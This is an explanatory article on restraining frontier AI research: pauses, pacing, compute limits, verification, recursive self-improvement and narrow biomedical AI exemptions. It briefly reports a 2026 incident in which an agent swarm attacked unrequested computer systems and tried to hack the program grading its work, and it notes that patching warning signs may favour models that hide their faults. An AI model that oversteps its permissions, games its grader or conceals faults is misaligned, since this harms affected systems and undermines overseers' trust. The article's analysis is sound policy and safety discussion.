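# Could AI research be deliberately restrained? Limits, verification, coordination and enforcement

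## What restraint in AI research means

Restraint in AI research means deliberately not doing, delaying or redirecting research that people could do. Proposals for it aim mainly at general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of intellectual work, including AI research, and especially at frontier models, the most capable of these systems at any given time. Supporters fear that people will lose control of these systems, or that someone will use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Opponents answer that restraint would delay cures and other benefits, let less careful companies or governments take the lead, and be impossible to enforce. Whether restraint is feasible and whether it is wise are different questions, but they are hard to separate because people's willingness to accept a limit depends partly on what they would have to give up.

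### A short history

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* magazine for "relinquishment", by which he meant giving up certain lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics whose products might copy themselves out of control. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading laboratory stopped. The institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it.

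In 2026 calls for restraint came from inside the industry. In June Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and two months later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that companies could share. Amodei had seen little sense in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He thinks today's models show enough good and bad behaviour that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

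### Redirection, pacing and halt

Redirection moves effort from general AI to narrower aims such as medicine. The usual example of a narrow system is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and can do almost nothing else. A company that moved chips and researchers from its next chatbot to successors of AlphaFold would be redirecting its research. This restrains general AI only if the money and people leave that field and nobody else replaces them, so proposals for redirection tend to include a limit on general AI.

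Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a small example from Anthropic in November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

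A halt stops development above a set limit until agreed conditions are met. The October 2025 statement calls for a halt on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement and public support.

People who share the same fears about AI disagree over whether to pace its development or halt it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful companies can build it safely. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He first understood Amodei to be offering to slow to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after reading about the 14 days. The comparison settles the disagreement only for readers who already believe that the precipice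 is close and that driving more slowly would not help anyone see it. Amodei argues for pacing because he thinks that slowing down would help people see the danger.

The two camps also overlap more than their slogans suggest. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In early December, Amodei said that the chances of China joining a pause were "very low", "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026).

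### Compute, algorithms and data

Three inputs drive AI progress: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run a model. Algorithms are the methods, and better ones achieve the same capability with less compute. Data is what a model learns from, such as text, images, scientific records and, increasingly, practice tasks with checkable answers.

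Researchers often combine compute and algorithmic efficiency into "effective compute", E = C × A, where C is the physical compute and A is how many times more efficient current methods are than those of a base year. A treaty that freezes C does not directly limit A. Suppose, for illustration, that A triples each year. After two years, a training run at the frozen C would match one that needed nine times as much compute when the treaty began. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to cut the permitted compute to a ninth of its original level.

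In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

Effort can also shift between stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for solving problems and behaving well. Pachocki's proposal would base common limits on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan objects that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower (better)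 loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. A limit on loss alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous route.

Blocking a single input to AI research can have little effect. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks while continuing its other research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model built at the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland suspects that the true figure is slightly higher.

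The best argument for limiting compute is that the inputs to AI progress depend on one another. People find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Anthropic describes large-scale research progress as depending mostly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. A cap on the compute that a company spends on research, which Lifland favours, would therefore slow progress in algorithms as well as growth in compute. Limiting data would do less to restrain general AI, because copies of the public text are everywhere and models can generate much of their own practice material.

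### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It comes in degrees. Companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips or to write code that filters data. In the most extreme form, a system designs and trains its own successor with no human involved, and the successor does the same. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and says that AI cannot yet do it.

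How far along the industry is remains contested, and most of the detailed evidence comes from one company. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

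AI models are weaker at judging what to try next. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path. A second model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time. That share fell to about 20% where the human's choice had already been strong.

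METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic from within and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence for that, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

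If AI speeds up the research that makes better AI, each gain shortens the wait for the next and leaves supporters of restraint less time to act. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR calculates that naively extrapolating this compounding acceleration predicts superintelligence within a year. Safety research, legislation and diplomacy do not obviously speed up at the same rate.

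The other worry is about control. Anthropic warns that rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, growing more frequent and harder to understand. Amodei cites a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but he fears a much more capable swarm with the same faults, perhaps 6 to 12 months later.

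Critics doubt the premise. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that more AI-written code shows a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". A subtler objection rests on Amdahl's law, which in computing says that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. But according to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The doubled pace seems fairly well established, but the urgency of restraint depends a good deal on the forecast that it will continue.

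### Four conditions for feasible restraint

Anthropic argues that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and that each party must be able to check that the others have stopped. Extending this argument to redirecting and pacing research gives four conditions: the limit must be definable, breaches must be detectable, parties must be willing to join, and cheating must have consequences.

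A limit needs wording that opposing lawyers would apply in the same way. "No recursive self-improvement" doesn't meet that standard, because the term covers everything from routine code-writing to full autonomy. A 14-day wait meets it more easily, though someone still has to decide which models count as advancing the frontier. Compute is easier to measure, but limits on it become outdated more easily, for the reasons above.

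Violations of limits on AI research are harder to detect than violations of most arms control agreements. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and it uses chips and electricity that have many lawful uses. Anthropic distinguishes detecting a violation from verifying compliance, a more demanding standard, and considers even detection much harder for AI than for other technologies.

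Restraint requires several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to agree to it. One company can pause alone, but the main result would be that another took the lead. Giansiracusa gives a slowdown "zero chance", arguing that even leaving China aside, Elon Musk "would never slow down".

In the simplest model of deterrence, a party complies when its gain from cheating is smaller than its expected loss, or G < p × L, where G is the gain, p is the chance that others catch it and L is what it then loses. For AI, G may be enormous, because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. If inspectors are weak and p is small, L has to be very large. A penalty may also fail to deter anyone if it arrives after the cheater has superintelligence.

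Some kinds of restraint need fewer of these conditions than others. Anthropic's 14-day wait requires no partner or penalty, and Lifland estimates that such a wait, kept up throughout the period of acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. An international halt would cause a much longer delay but needs all four conditions. The Next Web noted in *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* that in June 2026 no thresholds had been agreed, laboratories had no way to confirm that rivals had stopped, and no body had the standing to call a pause.

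### What two years of negotiation would cost

METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach about 27 hours. Suppose governments take two years to negotiate a treaty based on today's models. If the trend held, horizons would double about 6.7 times (24 / 3.6) in that period, a roughly 100-fold increase. The best public models would then reach about 2,700 hours by the time the treaty was signed, which is more than a year of full-time work.

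The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026) earlier put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would give only 11-fold growth over two years. A blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's method in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in either direction on a doubling time of 3.6 months gives between 67-fold and 170-fold growth over two years. The time horizons themselves were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

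In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) raises the more basic doubt that such tasks may not resemble real work. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems, because it equals about five doublings, or about 18 months of delay. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that ability in real work is growing more slowly than the chart implies.

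Even the elevenfold figure would make a limit hard to negotiate, and two years may be optimistic. Anthropic observes that verification regimes such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades to build. A limit based on the models available when talks begin could be obsolete by the time they end. This is one reason Lifland would have the United States pause AI research before negotiating, rather than after, to buy time and show China that it is serious, but Amodei rejects a pause by the United States alone.

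## Building medical and biological AI that stays narrow

Many people who want to halt general AI would like to keep the medicine it might bring. The simplest way to do both is to exempt biomedical systems from the halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, suggested such an exemption in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 essay for *TIME* magazine. The essay called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, including those by governments and militaries. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had "infinite freedom to write laws", he might make one exception, for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on text from the internet, and they would have to stop before it started "talking or planning".

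Yudkowsky would immediately drop the exception for biology if it complicated the ban even slightly. He did not say how it might, but it would make inspection harder. Under a total ban, inspectors only have to find large clusters of chips and check that they are off. If biology is exempt, some clusters stay on, and inspectors have to work out what each one is being used to train.

### Taking the scientists out of the science

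MIRI returned to the idea in September 2025, in *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*. The paper describes a hypothetical international project that does all the world's frontier research, has no deadline and stops at the first sign of danger. Such a project could train a model on biology papers, but MIRI advises against this.

Papers are a problem as training data because they also mention the world outside biology, including hospitals, computers and rival laboratories, and their wording carries clues about how their authors think. To predict a paper's text well, a language model has to learn something about the person who wrote it. MIRI therefore proposes having a weak AI read the papers and translate the medical facts and ideas into a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a second model on the translation alone.

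Suppose a paper reports that "to our surprise, and contrary to the Leiden group, the compound shrank tumours in nine of twelve mice". The translation would keep the compound, the species and the numbers, but drop the surprise and the disagreement with the Leiden group. From millions of such records, the second model could learn a great deal about tumours without training on any sentences about people, computers or itself.

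MIRI thinks that some subjects make an AI dangerous sooner than others. Its list includes programming, AI research, human psychology, game theory and decision theory, but not medicine. It considers every new ability a "safety burden", but some add more risk than others, so a medical AI project would aim for as much medical progress as possible using the less risky ones. MIRI thinks such a project might even find cures for cancer before its model showed the kind of warning signs that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was already showing in 2024. The project would have to stop at the first such sign. Developers today tend to try one patch after another until the sign disappears, which MIRI thinks favours models that hide their faults.

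Filtering would not keep a model narrow forever. MIRI calls the facts of medicine "shadows cast by a larger world" and expects that a model that reasoned well enough about them would start to infer what else that world contains, eventually including programming and machine learning. MIRI also does not recommend the project. It knows perhaps ten people it would trust to run such a project, and it would rather shut the research down.

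The proposal is only a sketch, and the translation may be its weak point. Published findings are often wrong, and scientists decide which to trust partly by asking who did the work, how carefully they did it, and who paid for it. Without that information, the second model would struggle to choose between two contradictory records about the same compound. The translator could keep some of it as numbers, such as sample sizes and counts of successful replications, but keeping more would also let the model learn more about the people involved.

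### Whether narrow training is enough

A filtered model also has to be good at medicine, and today's best systems in most fields are general ones. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) explored a possible reason using a toy problem. They trained small neural networks to tell whether certain positions in a string of bits held an odd or an even number of 1s. Each easy task involved four positions, and a hard task combined four easy ones to cover sixteen. When the training data mixed easy and hard tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one within two billion examples. None of the 40 learned it when the data contained only the hard task, because they had no easy tasks to build on.

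If biomedicine works like this, a model might need to learn ordinary reasoning from ordinary text before it could do difficult medical reasoning. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is contrived, and note that self-driving cars work without broad training on text. AlphaFold, too, learned from data about proteins. The need for broader training probably depends on the problem. Predicting how a protein folds seems to require no skills from outside biology, but working out why a drug failed in one hospital and not in another may require many.

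The alternative is to cut down a general model. The same researchers removed parts of a small language model and retrained the rest on Python code, which took less data than training a narrow model from scratch. But removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the model had no obvious "Python section" to keep. They also did not measure whether the trimmed language models had lost their other skills. A more basic drawback for anyone who wants a ban is that somebody has to build the general model first.

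### Tools, oracles and specific goals

Two other proposals focus less on what a model knows and more on what it does with that knowledge. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, describes "Tool AI" in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*. He classifies systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. An auction bidding program has only autonomy, a small language model has only generality, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo has only intelligence. Systems that combine two of these properties are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre would allow them with a good deal of care. He would forbid systems that combine high levels of all three. A biomedical model could therefore be highly intelligent, provided that it stayed narrow or left the decisions to people.

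Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants to build AI that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning the actions open to it. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals and few affordances. One part of it would propose theories that might explain the evidence, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. A researcher could ask for the probability that blocking a certain protein slows a disease, get a number with reasons, and then decide what to do.

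Bengio, Richardson and colleagues followed with a mathematical version in July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their method separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true" before training begins. Most ordinary text goes into the first category, along with its source and date. The second holds direct measurements, proofs and computations, as well as hypotheses for the model to judge. Training never rewards the model for the effects its answers have on the world. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would take coordinated errors across many answers and nothing in the training pushes toward them. The proof depends heavily on those assumptions. The paper lists requirements for sorting the text but gives no finished algorithm. In an online forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's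 Scientist AI*, a critic expects the method to fall short in both theory and practice, and the result to run into the same alignment failures as agents.

MIRI would remove human authors from the record, while Bengio would keep them and train the model to explain why people write what they write. Bengio's approach handles unreliable papers far better, but it produces a model that knows a lot about people, which MIRI lists among the things that make an AI dangerous sooner. Bengio's Scientist AI is also general-purpose. It would answer questions on any subject, and one of its intended uses is to help build superintelligent AI more safely. An exemption for narrow biomedical AI would therefore not cover it, even though it might be a safer kind of general AI.

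In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a different reason, that it is too vague to be a good research goal. They describe six "traps" that this goal makes worse. One is "generality debt", in which researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. For example, a company that promises a general intelligence to cure disease can avoid saying which disease, or what would count as success. They recommend many specific goals, chosen with more help from outside the field, and suggest spreading compute more evenly among them. They also argue that a better definition of AGI would not be enough, because the term would keep feeding hype under any definition.

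This kind of redirection only requires funders and researchers to change their goals, so it needs no inspectors. But a specific goal does not guarantee a narrow system, because a laboratory studying one rare cancer may well find that the latest general model is its best tool.

### The pull toward agents

Even a system that begins as a tool may not stay one. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen considers a model that sorts chemical structures into likely and unlikely drugs, leaving doctors to run the trials. Gwern expects such tools to lose out to agents, for two reasons.

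One reason to replace a tool with an agent is Amdahl's law. If a human overseer takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed, which is a strong incentive to remove the overseer. The other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to look at next. An agent that picks its own experiments can test the compounds where its predictions are least certain, while a classifier learns only from the data its makers supplied. An agent can also behave like a tool whenever acting would not help, so with enough experience it should never do worse than one.

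Other writers think a tool could become an agent without anyone choosing it. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that if someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan to reach a goal, that plan may be to put the tool in charge. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent, whatever its engineers want. Aguirre partly agrees, writing in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and having another program carry out each answer. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is now researching agentic extensions of the design, according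 to its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

Eric Drexler offered one reply in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. He argued that self-modifying agents become less useful as AI services spread, because the services can already do what people would want from such agents by the time the agents are easy to build. This argument offers little reassurance to supporters of restraint because it assumes that superintelligent services already exist.

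Much of the pressure to adopt agents comes from competition, which the law can restrain. Gwern allows that regulation might slow or even stop their adoption, though the pressure would remain. The pressure may also be weaker in medicine than in, say, financial trading. Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, nine of them spent in trials. An AI that found the drug instantly would save at most one year, and having a person approve its choice would add back perhaps a week. The pressure would be much stronger in the laboratory, where a robot could finish an experiment overnight and then sit idle until someone gave it new instructions.

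The objection is also weaker against a model that really is narrow. If someone puts AlphaFold in a loop and gives it a goal, the resulting agent can still only predict protein shapes. Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents, such as one that runs a drug-discovery robot, might be safe to operate if their abilities were limited enough, though they do not rule out several such agents colluding.

### Abilities that spill over

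Experiments can partly settle how narrow a model stays, and one gives supporters of the biology exception some reason to worry. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of DNA, on puzzles unrelated to biology. They prepared 100 rules for transforming strings of eight bits, such as flipping every bit, and wrote the strings in DNA letters. Then they showed the models up to 128 examples of a rule and asked them to apply it to a new string.

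With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo 2 got more than 40% of the answers right, compared with nearly 35% for Qwen3-14B, a language model trained with similar compute. Always guessing the most common answer among the examples did worse than any of these models. Breslow and colleagues warn that the format may have favoured Evo 2, and they claim only to have shown that it can learn from examples in its input. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) examines the same kind of learning in another class of biological models.

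Picking up a new rule from examples is one of the skills that make language models general, and here it appeared in a model trained without any human language. Filtering the training data therefore seems to limit what a model knows more reliably than how it can reason. MIRI allows for this in its proposal, since it expects a good medical model to need fairly general powers of prediction. The DNA model is still far from being able to program. The puzzles were simple, the model failed more than half of them, and the version with 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did about as well as the one with 7 billion. Even so, regulators could not certify a model as narrow from a list of its training data alone. They would have to test it on unrelated tasks, and repeat the tests as it grew.

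### Misuse

Even a strictly narrow model can be dangerous if it specializes in biology. Biological design tools help people find molecules or genetic sequences with chosen properties, and someone could choose harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues write that even a Scientist AI could be abused to design biological weapons, and their 2026 safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse. Redirecting thousands of researchers from chatbots to biology could increase this risk, because the design tools would improve faster.

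Developers can respond by controlling who uses the tools. Aguirre thinks that improved versions of today's safeguards may be enough if developers manage access responsibly. But users can usually remove the safeguards once a model's weights are published, so he wants strong limits on what anyone may release. Such limits would conflict with the norm of sharing in academic biology, where models such as Evo 2 are available for anyone to download and modify.

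Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute, which led the work on Evo 2, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Turning a design into a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. A narrow design tool does not teach laboratory work, but a general model might help a beginner do it. Restraining general AI while keeping design tools would therefore reduce the danger of misuse, but experts with bad intentions would keep the tools most useful to them.

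### Five questions for two systems

The case for an exemption depends on which systems it would cover. Biologists use both specialised models and AI agents, which can serve the same medical purpose but differ in almost every other way. The table compares a typical protein-design model with an autonomous biomedical research agent on five questions. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) calls this kind of agent an "AI Scientist". Such an agent proposes hypotheses, designs experiments, runs them in an automated laboratory, studies the results and starts again. The example assumes that the agent runs on a general language model.

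| Question | Protein-design model | Autonomous research agent |
|---|---|---|
| What did it learn from? | Protein sequences and structures | Internet text, scientific papers and computer code |
| What can it produce? | New protein sequences | Text, code, plans and instructions to laboratory machines |
| What does it do without a person? | Answers one request at a time | Runs the whole research cycle repeatedly |
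| How much compute did training take? | Anywhere from about 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP | Perhaps 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP |
| What else can it do? | Little of practical use, though it may pick up simple abstract rules | Most work done at a computer, including AI research |

The protein model is narrow in its data, outputs and autonomy, but compute is a poorer guide to narrowness. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP if GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25, a common estimate. The largest Evo 2 model used 2.25 × 10^24, about 11,000 times as much as AlphaFold, though it handles only DNA. MIRI has proposed a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would have stopped that Evo 2 model from being trained. A compute limit low enough to cover small general models will also cover some large biological ones, unless the law exempts them.

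The agent fails all five criteria except purpose. With different instructions and software, it could study how to train better AI models instead of how to treat disease. Requiring a person to approve each experiment would improve its result on autonomy but not on the other four criteria.

Some definitions of "narrow" include general models. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) calls a system narrow if people have to adapt it when its circumstances change, however much it can do. Most of today's general models are narrow by that definition. A treaty that adopted it would restrain almost nothing, though the distinction may be useful to engineers.

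Systems that combine models are harder to judge. A general agent can use a protein-design model as one of its tools, so a model that passes on its own can become part of a system that fails. Regulators would have to assess the whole system, including the agent that runs it. An agent built around a model like the one MIRI describes would be highly autonomous, but its knowledge would be limited to biology. Aguirre's rule would permit such an agent and Bengio's might, but Yudkowsky's would not, because the agent plans.

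An exemption for "medical AI" would admit the general agent if it were defined by purpose. Defining it by data, outputs and tested abilities would keep that agent out, but would also deny biologists some of the most capable systems they could use. How much this would set back medicine is a separate question, as is whether inspectors could spot general research disguised as medical work. Yudkowsky's brief wording from 2023 already covers three of the five questions by ruling out internet text, talking and planning. But it includes no test of what else a model can do, which Evo 2 would have needed.

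## What medicine would gain or lose

An exemption for narrow biomedical AI would preserve only part of what general AI might do for patients, and how much depends on what is holding medicine back. If medicine is short of talented researchers, general AI could do the work of enormous numbers of them, and narrow tools would be a poor substitute. General AI would help less if the shortage is of patient records, trial sites or money, because it would face the same shortages as human researchers.

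### The case for a virtual biologist

Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, made the best-known case for general AI in medicine in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks many biologists underrate AI because they picture it as a way to analyse data. He imagines "a virtual biologist" that does everything human biologists do, including inventing new ways to measure things and running experiments through laboratory robots.

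Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that comes from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The same few people often make several such discoveries, sometimes with little money. Amodei concludes that talent is scarce and that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could do so in one year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

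McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists the advances Amodei foresees, including treatment or prevention of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers. In 2024 Amodei counted the years to these advances from the arrival of "powerful AI". By September 2026 he was writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, in an essay that also called for slower progress. Ray Dogum, who edits a trade publication on drug discovery, wrote of curing most diseases within ten years that "it's just not going to happen" (*Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*).

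The CRISPR example is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is easy to see in hindsight which neglected idea deserved attention. In 1990 CRISPR was one of thousands of curiosities, most of which led nowhere, and a cleverer biologist would still have needed experiments to tell which ones mattered. But if Amodei is even half right, patients would lose a lot from redirection. He regards AlphaFold as proof that AI can solve important problems in biology, but also as "a narrow tool in a narrow domain", and he expects the large gains to come from speeding up the whole research process.

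### Measurements, datasets and institutions

Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, thinks Amodei has misidentified the problem. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), she argues that medicine already has more brilliant scientists than it can use. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs approved each year has stayed flat for decades. Her father had oesophageal cancer, and the five-year survival rate was 20% when she looked it up soon after starting medical school in 2011 and 21.9% fourteen years later.

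Javorsky says the real shortages are of good measurements, large datasets and institutions that reward the right work. She told IEEE Spectrum in *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* that doctors mostly start measuring people once they are ill, which leaves little data on how disease begins. She would fund the AI tools that already help with cancer, promising areas of biology, and reform of the institutions that slow medicine down. She compares the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that she says private markets were expected to spend on building superintelligence in 2026.

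Scientists can publish a great deal without understanding much more, so a short doubling time is weak evidence about whether insight is scarce. A halt on general AI also would not send the $540 billion to cancer laboratories, because most of the investors would look for profit elsewhere.

Amodei's virtual biologist would also work on the shortage of measurements by inventing better instruments. It would have more trouble with the shortage of data. Cancer records are scattered across incompatible datasets, and the World Economic Forum (2026) published an argument that AI cannot make sense of cancer treatment until institutions agree on standards and pool their data. A hospital's refusal to share its records is a legal and commercial problem that a better scientist might not solve.

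### What narrow and general systems have done so far

AlphaFold is the strongest evidence for narrow AI. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100 in a 2020 contest to predict protein shapes, and Google DeepMind has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold also supports Javorsky's point about data, because it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories and shared over five decades, and few other problems in medicine have a comparable archive. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with drug-like molecules. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, planned to have its first drug candidates in human trials by the end of 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业* (2026).

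The best clinical evidence comes from rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI built for drug discovery to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a candidate ready for formal safety studies. It also describes a first safety trial in 78 healthy people.

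In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) then tested the drug on patients. They randomly assigned 71 adults in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, while everyone stayed on their usual medicines (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*). The main aim was to check safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out, which normally falls as the disease advances. That volume rose by 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group (*The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*).

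A gap of nearly 120 millilitres in 12 weeks is impressive, but each group had only about 18 people. The 95% confidence interval for the placebo group ran from a loss of 116.1 millilitres to a gain of 75.6, and the quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. Xu and colleagues called for larger and longer trials. Insilico Medicine (2026) dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial in September 2026, 15 months after the earlier results came out, a wait nearly as long as the drug's discovery.

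No drug discovered by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by autumn 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. People disagree over whether it counts as discovered by AI, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* describes a similar dispute over a cancer vaccine that many people in Silicon Valley credited to AI. The vaccine's first human trial began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

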